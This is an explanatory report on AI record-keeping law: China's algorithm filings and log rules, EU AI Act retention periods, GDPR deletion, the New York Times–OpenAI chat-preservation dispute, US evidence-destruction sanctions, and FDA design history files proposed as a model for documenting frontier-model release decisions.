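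The start-up's logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who checked a result. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that recording individuals would require changes to the software and could conflict with data privacy. Companies can reduce the intrusion by storing a link to a CV instead of a copy, and by replacing names with codes such as R-12 and keeping the key separately. According to VDE, the international draft includes user identities only where privacy permits and limits long-term storage to logs needed for a legal or regulatory purpose. These measures can disadvantage the applicant, because if the retailer deletes the key or the CV too early, it can no longer ask the recruiter what happened or rerun her application.

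## China's algorithm filings and log-retention rules

China's rules apply to AI services offered to the public, regardless of how much computing power the developer used to train the model. They grew out of the state's regulation of online content. In 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, began requiring companies to file information about the algorithms that select what people see online. It later extended this duty to AI that generates content. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the resulting registry as a cornerstone of Chinese AI regulation. The log-retention duties come mainly from a cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017. They cover ordinary chatbots as well as AI in sensitive areas such as hiring.

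### Which services must file

Three sets of rules require filings. The rules on recommendation algorithms, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), have applied since March 2022 and cover services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information, or to assign work.

The deep-synthesis rules, which cover the use of AI to generate or edit text, voices, images, video or virtual scenes, followed in January 2023 (AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview for companies, explains that these rules require filings from both the company that runs a service and any "technical supporter" that supplies the technology. One company can have both roles. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its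 consumer app and again for its business products.

The third set, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has applied since August 2023 to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A company could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without filing under these measures, while a start-up with a modest public chatbot would have to file.

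All three sets of rules limit the duty to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". None defines these phrases, which roughly mean that a service could shape public opinion or prompt people to act together. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise, says that in practice the CAC has applied them to typical chatbots and image generators, and possibly to some products meant only for businesses. The same services must also undergo security assessments. In 2026 China added measures on human-like interactive services.

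### What an algorithm filing contains

Under the recommendation rules, a provider has 10 working days after starting its service to file the following information:

- its name, the form of the service and the field of application;
- the type of algorithm;
- a report assessing its own algorithm;
- the text it proposes to publish.

If the materials are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the filing. The provider must show the number on its website or app and link to the published information. It must report any change within 10 working days.

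The public part of each filing contains very little. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) studied the first 30 published filings and found that most were a single page with six kinds of short answer. The filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, described the algorithm in terms an outsider could have guessed. The algorithm added up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplied the total by an interaction rate.

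Sheehan and Du examined screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that the regulator receives more than it publishes. Companies had to name every training dataset and its source, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. They also had to upload the self-assessment as a separate file. The manual didn't show what the self-assessment had to cover, and Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code.

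The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since replaced its earlier filing system. Since 9 November 2026, a single website has handled filings for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, according to the CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The public can search it by company name, filing name or number, according to the technology news site IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线，可一体化开展生成式人工智能、算法等备案* (2026). The new forms may contain different questions from those in the 2022 manual.

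The regulator must cancel a filing that a provider obtained by hiding relevant facts or submitting false materials, and in serious cases it also fines the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). None of the three sets of rules requires a company to keep its own copy of the filing, or the test results behind its self-assessment, for any stated period. The lasting record is the regulator's copy, and officials must keep any commercial secrets in it confidential.

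### The separate filing for generative AI

The generative AI measures require a security assessment and an ordinary algorithm filing. In practice, the CAC has added a second, more demanding procedure. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement, under which the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial office. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

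Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided companies through both procedures. They described the algorithm filing as largely a formality. The generative AI filing worked roughly as follows:

1. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
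2. It gives officials test accounts before launch.
3. Officials, or outside agencies acting for them, test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
4. The CAC accepts the filing and publishes the service's name.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded the documents. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, which quotes a *Wired* article, reports that local offices forward applications to the central CAC for final approval. Developers must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk, including age and gender discrimination, psychological harm and "violating core socialist values".

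Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators were treating registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, since officials could test a product and keep it offline.

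The procedure is lighter for an app that only calls a model someone else has already filed. Its provider registers with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026.

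Filings have grown quickly. Cui (2025) gives official totals of 64 services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. Another 497 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. The totals don't show how strict the tests are, because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

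### Logs and labels

The main retention period is in the Cybersecurity Law, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates as amended. Companies that run networks or online services must monitor and record how their networks operate, as well as security incidents, and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The AI rules add more specific duties:

| Rule | What the company must keep | Period |
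|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Logs of network operation and security incidents | At least six months |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 49 | Records of banned content that users published | None stated |
| Deep-synthesis rules, Articles 10, 11 and 16 | Logs of the service, and records of illegal, harmful or false content | None stated; Article 16 refers to other laws |
| Generative AI measures, Article 14 | Records of users' illegal activities | None stated |
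| Labelling measures, Article 9 | Logs of AI content supplied without a visible label | At least six months |

It isn't clear whether a company must keep complete chatbot conversations. Login times and server errors clearly concern the operation of a network, but the text of a conversation may not. The generative AI measures forbid companies from illegally retaining inputs and usage records that could identify a user. A company can keep such records if another law requires them, but a possible future need would be a poor reason to store everything.

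China's labelling measures (AGORA, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible notice on much AI-generated content. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may supply a file without the visible notice if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it, but the provider must then keep logs. According to *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, these logs must include information about who received the file.

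The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It added an article on AI and raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The AI article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it does not require companies to keep any new records.

The changes to the fines matter more for logs. Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains that under the original law, authorities responded to a first failure to keep six months of logs with a warning and an order to fix the problem. They can now also fine the company 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for a first failure. If the company refuses to comply or the failure harms cybersecurity, the fine rises to as much as 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), and the managers responsible can be fined personally. If the consequences are exceptionally severe,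 the fine can reach 10 million yuan. These are small sums for a large developer, but the law directly punishes a failure to keep logs, whereas California's penalty clause does not cover the state's retention duty.

### Launching a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to launch Cedar, an imaginary public chatbot that can also make videos. It would have to file or submit:

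- an algorithm filing, with the self-assessment and a short text for the public;
- a generative AI filing, with the five attachments and test accounts for officials;
- materials on how it labels AI-generated content;
- updates when the filed information changes.

After launch, it would have to keep:

- network and security logs for at least six months;
- logs of videos it supplied without a visible label, also for at least six months;
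- records of banned content and of users' illegal activities, for which the rules state no period.

The company would also have to check users' identities, for example through their mobile numbers. If it had built Cedar on a model that another developer had already filed, it could register the app locally instead of making the full generative AI filing, but it would still have to keep the logs.

Suppose a user asks Cedar for an unlabelled video of a dam collapsing and posts it as real news. The police find the company's code and the content number in the file's metadata. The Cybersecurity Law requires the company to assist the police with lawful criminal investigations, so it looks up the number in its logs and finds the account that received the video, along with the account's verified phone number. This tracing fails if the user has removed the metadata, for example by filming the screen,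 or if the company has deleted the logs after six months.

An investigator would find it harder to learn why the company released Cedar. Suppose a test before launch showed that Cedar, like Alder, sometimes helped novices break into computers, and a manager decided to release it anyway. The company might mention the test in its security self-assessment, but the filing and log rules don't expressly require it to record the manager's reasons or keep the test transcripts.

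### Content control, traceability and catastrophic risk

The example reflects the rules' main purpose, which is to control content. The generative AI measures begin their list of duties with upholding "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or violence. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be central to the official tests. Recent enforcement fits this purpose. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a legal bulletin covering late 2025, describes regulators pursuing AI impersonation of public figures and missing labels, both visible and hidden. An engineer at a national cybersecurity centre, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, wrote that the labelling measures would help make AI "auditable, supervised, and traceable".

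Critics can describe the system as a tool of censorship and surveillance that produces few useful safety records, because the keyword list documents what a chatbot refuses to discuss and the logs are more useful for identifying users than for explaining the developer's decisions. Sheehan and Du add that the state decides what counts as a security risk and doesn't invite citizens to evaluate the algorithms for bias. They also doubt that the CAC has the expertise to understand everything it receives. In one reported meeting, staff from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials.

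The filing system looks better from the regulator's position. The CAC keeps its own copy of a company's documents, which the company can't later rewrite. It also tests the chatbot before the public can use it and can refuse the filing. Sheehan and Du argue that even a basic registry shows officials what they don't know and gives them a basis for demanding more. The generative AI measures already allow inspectors to ask about training data and algorithms and to require technical help. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system of this kind could one day help govern risks from frontier models. The CAC could, for example, add questions about biological weapons to its tests and require companies to submit their own results.

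There is little evidence that the CAC uses the filing system to address catastrophic risk, though the favourable reading is persuasive about the system's potential. Sheehan and Du thought the self-assessments might cover the misuse of generative AI, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check, because the assessments aren't public. Unlike the American state laws, the filing rules don't require companies to set danger thresholds in advance or to report on internal use. Even rigorous official tests of Cedar wouldn't cover a stronger model that Cedar's developer kept for its own staff.

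## How long records must be kept, and when they must be deleted

China's six-month minimum for network logs is among the shortest retention periods in these laws. The longest is ten years, which Article 18 of the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Other provisions require developers of general-purpose models to keep different documents, also for ten years.

### The ten-year rule for high-risk systems

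Article 18, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires a provider to keep five classes of document available to national authorities:

- the technical documentation;
- the documentation of its quality management system;
- the documentation of any changes that notified bodies approved;
- any decisions and other documents that notified bodies issued;
- the EU declaration of conformity.

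Providers can assess most hiring tools themselves, without a notified body, so the file for a typical hiring tool would hold only the technical documentation, the quality documents and the declaration.

The retention period ends ten years after the provider puts the system on the market or into service, even if it is still in use. An employer could therefore be using an unchanged tool in its twelfth year after the provider has destroyed the file explaining its design. EU product law usually treats each unit as reaching the market separately, which could extend the period for software sold in copies. It is less clear how this rule would apply to a tool that runs on the provider's own servers.

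Each member state must decide how the documents will stay available if a provider or authorised representative established on its territory goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten years end. For example, it might require the liquidator to store the documents, or take a copy itself.

Article 18 is easier to enforce than the five-year rule in the American state laws. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers that fail to keep the file.

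### Where the ten years for models come from

Article 53, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires providers of general-purpose models to "draw up and keep up-to-date" their documentation, but this duty has no stated retention period. A provider that replaced its 2027 file with a new one in 2028 could argue that it had complied.

The ten-year period comes partly from the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), under which signatories must keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code's safety chapter sets the same minimum for detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and mitigations.

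The other source, Article 54 of the EU AI Act, is binding. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there before selling a general-purpose model. Under Article 54(3)(b), the representative must be able to keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. This copy could remain available if the developer collapses, which matters because Article 18's bankruptcy rule doesn't cover models.

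If an American developer refuses to sign the Code, its representative must still keep its documentation for ten years. A European developer that refuses has no representative, so neither the Code nor Article 54 sets a fixed period for it. Article 54 also doesn't mention earlier versions of the documentation, so a representative might keep only the latest one.

### The dates for one model

Suppose Birch's developer is American and has signed the Code. It releases Birch in the EU and the three states on 1 March 2027. On 1 June 2028, it updates Birch and launches a hiring tool built on it. It withdraws Birch on 1 September 2030. The table is based on the assumption that the states' five years begin when the developer publishes the redacted document.

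| Record | Rule | Company must keep it until |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's original model documentation | EU Code | 1 March 2037 |
| Representative's copy of the documentation | AI Act, Article 54 | 1 March 2037 |
| Detailed descriptions of evaluations and mitigations | EU Code | 1 March 2037 or later |
| Key safety decisions | EU Code | No date stated |
| Information on a serious incident in October 2029 | EU Code | October 2034 or later |
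| Hiring tool's technical file | AI Act, Article 18 | 1 June 2038 |
| Hiring tool's log for 1 July 2028 | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | 1 January 2029 or later |
| Network log for 1 July 2028, if the company also served China | China's Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2029 or later |
| Text redacted from the March 2027 transparency report | California, New York and Illinois | 1 March 2032 |
| Full test results and transcripts | California, New York and Illinois | No duty to keep them |
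| Replicable test records | SB 1047 (vetoed) and the original RAISE Act (replaced) | 1 September 2035 |

The update doesn't necessarily restart the ten years. The Code refers to "updated versions of the same model", so the documentation written in June 2028 would have the original end date, and the company would keep it for less than nine years. If the update counted as a new model, the company would keep the documentation until June 2038.

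SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required developers to keep test records for as long as a model was deployed or available, plus five years. Birch was on sale for only three and a half years, so this period would end before the EU's fixed ten years. The American period would be longer for any model on sale for more than five years. If Birch stayed on sale until March 2040, a fixed ten-year rule would let the company destroy its records three years before it withdrew the model, while the American formula would require the company to keep them until 2045.

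The American formula suits investigations better, because a model can cause harm for as long as people use it. But nobody can calculate the end date when the model is released. The formula would also be hard to apply to a model with downloadable weights, which the developer can't recall.

### When privacy law requires deletion

In the EU, a company can also break the law by keeping records for too long. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, which in these files includes applicants' CVs, users' conversations and the names of staff who signed test reports. A company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask a company to erase their data.

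Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data where EU or national law obliges it to, and refuse a request for erasure on that ground. Article 18 of the AI Act imposes such an obligation. A tester who signed a report on the hiring tool in 2028 and left in 2030 couldn't normally require the company to remove her name from the report.

Privacy law has more influence over logs, because it can override the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26. If the company wanted to keep an applicant's log for five years, it would need a reason for the four and a half years beyond that minimum, such as a realistic prospect of discrimination claims. The Code gives weaker support than the Act for keeping personal data because it is voluntary. A signatory probably can't treat the Code's ten-year retention period as a legal obligation and would have to show a legitimate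 interest in proving its compliance.

The AI Act also requires providers to delete some data. Under strict conditions, a provider may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the data's retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Years later, an investigator might therefore find a signed report that a hiring tool had passed a bias test, but not the data needed to repeat it. The provider could preserve some of the evidence by keeping the test method, the code and the totals for each group, which needn't identify anyone.

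### The New York Times and OpenAI's deleted chats

A duty to preserve records overrides ordinary retention periods once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. It can require the company to keep material that users have asked it to delete, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. ChatGPT's output logs, which contain users' conversations, could show how often the chatbot reproduced those articles. In January 2024, the Times wrote to OpenAI to remind it to preserve the logs. A year later, the Times and other news organisations asked the federal court in Manhattan to order OpenAI to do so.

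Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. The plaintiffs renewed their request in May 2025, and Wang granted it on 13 May. *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

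OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats were irrelevant because it had kept tens of billions of others, and that saving them was out of proportion to the needs of the case. She rejected the request on 16 May in a second *Order* (2025). OpenAI's argument about relevance assumed that the deleted chats resembled the ones it kept, but Wang had already pointed out that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete the evidence. She left the question of proportionality open and invited proposals to narrow the order.

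In June, OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (OpenAI, 2025), it called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI told users on its website that it was complying because the law required it to, but it didn't say whether the order violated the GDPR. The GDPR posed a difficulty because its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, not an American court order.

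The two sides agreed to end the continuing duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the plaintiffs had named. The agreement did not change the parties' ordinary duties to preserve evidence.

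Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of the surviving chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed searching for the relevant conversations instead. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal. She postponed a decision on sanctions.

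The plaintiffs filed a fuller sanctions motion in July. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They also allege that OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the ones originally chosen. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

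OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson calls the allegations "blatantly false" in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). In its formal reply, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's summary, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The sanctions motion appears to be still undecided, and the main case is also unresolved. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

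The dispute was about users' conversations, but a court could apply the same duty to records of a developer's safety tests. The plaintiffs' account also suggests that a preservation order can come too late. The court issued this one nearly 17 months after the lawsuit was filed, and an order can't restore chats that a company has already deleted.

### Penalties for destroying evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. The court's powers then depend on the damage and the party's intent:

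- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as allowing evidence about the deletion.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court may presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do the same, or decide the whole case against the party.

In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a court must find intent more likely than not before imposing the harsher measures, so carelessness isn't enough. Under a separate rule, Rule 37(b), courts can punish disobedience of a court order without proof of that intent. In the OpenAI dispute, the plaintiffs therefore rely mainly on the general duty to preserve evidence for chats lost before Wang's order of 13 May 2025. For later losses, they can also argue that OpenAI disobeyed the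 court.

Destroying records can also be a crime. Under Section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The section applies even if the investigation has not started, as long as the person acted in contemplation of it. It could apply, for example, to an engineer who deleted Birch's hacking tests after hearing that the FBI was looking into an attack on a clinic.

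The section covers matters within the jurisdiction of federal agencies, but state officials enforce the frontier AI laws. Someone who deleted the same tests to frustrate California's Attorney General might have to be prosecuted under state law instead. Section 135 of California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to deliberately destroy evidence, but only if the person knows it is about to be produced in a trial or investigation.

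### A release decision in disappearing messages

Suppose that in February 2027 the four members of Birch's release committee argue about the launch on an app that deletes messages after 24 hours. The head of safety wants two more weeks of hacking tests. The head of product replies that a competitor will launch first, and the committee votes three to one for release. In June, a criminal uses Birch to attack a hospital, which sues in August.

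None of the three state laws would have required the company to keep the messages, because their five-year rule covers only text redacted from published documents. The company might have had to keep them if it had committed in its own framework to recording the committee's deliberations. Article 18 wouldn't have required it either, because Birch is a model and not a high-risk system. Even for the hiring tool, the article doesn't list internal correspondence among the records to be kept.

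The EU Code comes closest, because the company would need to include some account of the committee's approval in its Model Report. But it could write that account after the messages had disappeared, and leave out the vote and the objection.

If the company could not foresee a dispute in February, it had no duty to preserve the messages and could lawfully let them disappear. After the attack in June, it would have to turn off automatic deletion, but this would save only later messages. The hospital could still question the four committee members under oath, though their memories might differ.

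The answer would change if a clinic's lawyers had written to the company in January, blaming an earlier attack on a filter that Birch also used. The company could then foresee a lawsuit in which messages about the filter would be relevant, and letting those messages disappear could lead to sanctions under Rule 37(e). An internal memo recommending the app because it left nothing for plaintiffs to find would be strong evidence of intent.

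American judges have reached different results on similar facts. In *Epic Games v. Google*, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had left employees to decide whether to save chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. He later told the jury it could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. In the government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice in 2024 but declined to sanction the company.

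The company might defend the app on privacy grounds. Storage limitation is a good reason to delete casual conversation, but it hardly justifies keeping no minutes, because a dated paragraph giving the four names, the vote and the objection would contain very little personal data.

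## The design history file in medical devices as a model

US rules for medical devices require a dated record of each formal design review, including the names of the people who took part. Birch's release committee failed to make this kind of record. From the late 1990s until February 2026, device manufacturers kept their review records in a design history file, which had to show that they had designed the device under their own approved plan.

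The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, introduced the file after Congress found that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of device recalls. Congress gave the FDA power over the design stage in 1990. The FDA used that power in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) to add design controls to its existing manufacturing rules. The controls, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014), applied to all medium-risk and high-risk devices and to some low-risk ones, including any that run on software.

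### One device through the file

A company designing an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, starts with a plan. The plan describes the design work, assigns responsibility for it and explains how groups such as the software and electrical teams will work together. The company must update and approve the plan as the design develops.

The company next sets the design inputs, which are the requirements the pump has to meet. For example, a 65-decibel alarm might have to sound within 30 seconds of a blockage. The inputs must address the pump's intended use and the needs of patients and users, and a designated person signs and dates them. The company also needs a procedure for dealing with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements. The design outputs are the drawings, software and specifications that engineers produce to meet the inputs. These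 must include or refer to acceptance criteria, and someone must sign them before release.

The company holds formal design reviews at suitable stages. Each review must include people from every function concerned with that stage, any specialists needed, and at least one person who has no direct responsibility for the stage. The file records the results, the date and the reviewers' names, but it doesn't have to record who disagreed.

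Verification checks the outputs against the inputs. Engineers might block the pump's tube 100 times and measure how long the alarm takes to sound. Validation checks whether the finished pump meets its users' needs, and it requires testing production units in real or simulated use. The pump could pass verification but fail validation if the alarm reaches the required 65 decibels but nurses can't hear it on a busy ward. For both, the file must give the method, the date and the names of the people who did the work.

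During design transfer, the company makes sure that the factory's specifications match the design. If engineers later want a quieter motor, they must document, check, review and approve the change before introducing it. The file may hold all these records or serve as an index to documents kept in several places.

### The new file, and who can read it

On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of these rules with the Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Many manufacturers had been complying with both sets of requirements. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimated that a single set would save the industry about $532 million a year after costs.

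The term "design history file" no longer appears in the regulation. Clause 7.3.10 of the standard instead requires a "design and development file", which must contain or refer to the records that show compliance with the design requirements. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall. The standard still requires the names of those who take part in a design review, but unlike the old requirements, it doesn't expressly require an independent reviewer, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the file.

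Under the old rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), manufacturers had to keep the file for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after its release for sale. Under FDA guidance, they could estimate that life from service records or market analyses. The standard sets a similar period, based on a lifetime that the manufacturer defines. An AI developer could easily abuse this formula, because a model doesn't wear out. A developer that gave Birch an expected life of one year could destroy the file after two years, well before California's five-year period for redacted text ends.

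Inspectors can read the file during an inspection. If a manufacturer keeps records elsewhere, the FDA expects to see them within a working day or two. The penalty is also much stronger than in the state AI laws. Under the current text of eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), breaking any applicable requirement makes a device "adulterated", and selling an adulterated device is illegal. The FDA can therefore act against a pump that works properly if its design review is missing.

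### The exemption for audit reports

Until 2026, inspectors could not routinely read reports of a company's internal quality audits, supplier audits, or management reviews, in which executives assess the quality system. They could read the procedures for producing these reports, and could ask an executive to certify in writing that the company had carried out the audits and reviews.

The usual argument for this exemption is that auditors write more frankly if they don't expect a regulator to read their reports. When the FDA proposed to end it, several commenters objected that manufacturers needed it to keep their reports complete and useful. The FDA ended it anyway, replying that regulators in other countries could already see such reports, that companies had them readily available, and that its own inspectors could already see the complaints, defects and corrective actions behind them. This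 reply addresses the burden on companies but not directly the concern about frankness. It is most persuasive for companies that already showed their reports to foreign regulators, since their auditors already expected a regulator to read them.

The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of questions and answers, confirms that inspectors may read all three kinds of report and may review records made before February 2026. An official quoted by The FDA Group, a consultancy, confirmed that this includes old reports that the exemption used to cover. Inspectors may therefore read a blunt report that an auditor wrote in 2024 expecting no inspector to see it.

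In practice, inspectors may not open these reports often. According to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, an official explained that inspectors need a reason to look, such as signs of poor risk management. But the regulation contains no such limit. If lawmakers promise AI developers confidentiality for candid safety reviews, they should also settle whether a later rule can remove that confidentiality from reviews already written.

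### The proposal to use the file for AI

The idea of adapting the file to AI comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google. They proposed an audit that a company's own staff would carry out before launching an AI product, in five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm.
2. Mapping: they identify the people involved and the ways the product could fail.
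3. Collection: they gather the documents on the data and the model.
4. Testing: they try to make the product fail.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and recommend what to do.

The last stage produces an "algorithmic design history file", which collects the documents from the whole process. It should show that the company developed the product in line with its ethical values, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. It should also help auditors reconstruct the key decisions and events.

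The paper describes an imaginary consultancy with two projects, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that detects smiles. A false alarm from the screening tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. A design history file for the tool would show whether managers had seen warnings of these harms before they approved it. The paper's full worked example covers only the photo booth and omits the design history file, so the paper describes such a file but doesn't include a sample.

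A device maker must meet a standard set by law, and a government inspector can check its file. In Raji and colleagues' version for AI, the company's own principles are the standard and its own employees do the checking. The researchers acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that regulated industries use internal audits as only one of several required checks. They also let auditors write missing documents themselves, which may help the auditors understand the product but makes the file weaker evidence of what people knew at the time.

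No law requires this kind of file for frontier models. The closest legal equivalent is the EU's technical file for high-risk systems. *Certified Safe* (2024) borrows a different part of device regulation and argues that frontier AI should require a regulator's approval. In August 2026, the FDA proposed confidential files on the general-purpose models inside medical devices.

### A file for Birch

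The device file could transfer to Birch like this:

| Part of the device file | Equivalent for Birch |
|---|---|
| Plan | A schedule of safety tests before, during and after training, with the people responsible for each |
| Inputs | Capability thresholds, signed before testing: for example, the filtered model must help novice hackers in under 5% of attempts |
| Outputs | The trained model, the filter and the standing instructions, each with a version number |
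| Reviews | Dated meetings before training, after training and before release, with names and an independent member |
| Verification | Evaluations against the thresholds: the filtered model helped in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4% |
| Validation | Trials of the finished product with realistic users, tools and amounts of time |
| Transfer | A check that customers receive the same model and filter that the company tested |
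| Changes | New tests and a signed approval before each update |

Signatories of the EU Code already define capability tiers and report their evaluations. A file modelled on the design history file would add named reviewers at each stage and a separate validation step. Birch might pass its evaluation when novices have an hour for each attempt, but fail a validation trial in which they have a week and hacking tools.

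A design history file would have improved the record of Birch's release in February 2027. The company would have had to hold a formal review and record the date, the reviewers' names and the result. But the result might have read "approved for release", with no mention of the three-to-one vote or the head of safety's request for two more weeks of tests. A law modelled on the device file would also need to require companies to record objections and the reasons for overruling them.

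Capability thresholds also differ from most of a pump's requirements because they describe something the product must not be able to do. Testers can confirm that a pump's alarm works by setting it off, but if Birch fails to help in 192 of 200 attempts, they have shown only that they failed with the methods they used. The true rate could also be above the limit, as with Alder's 50 attempts, so the signed inputs would have to state how many attempts are enough.

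### A product with no single use

A device's intended use determines how strict its design controls are. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm could identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. Birch can write software, translate contracts and plan experiments, so it has no single intended use to base its requirements on.

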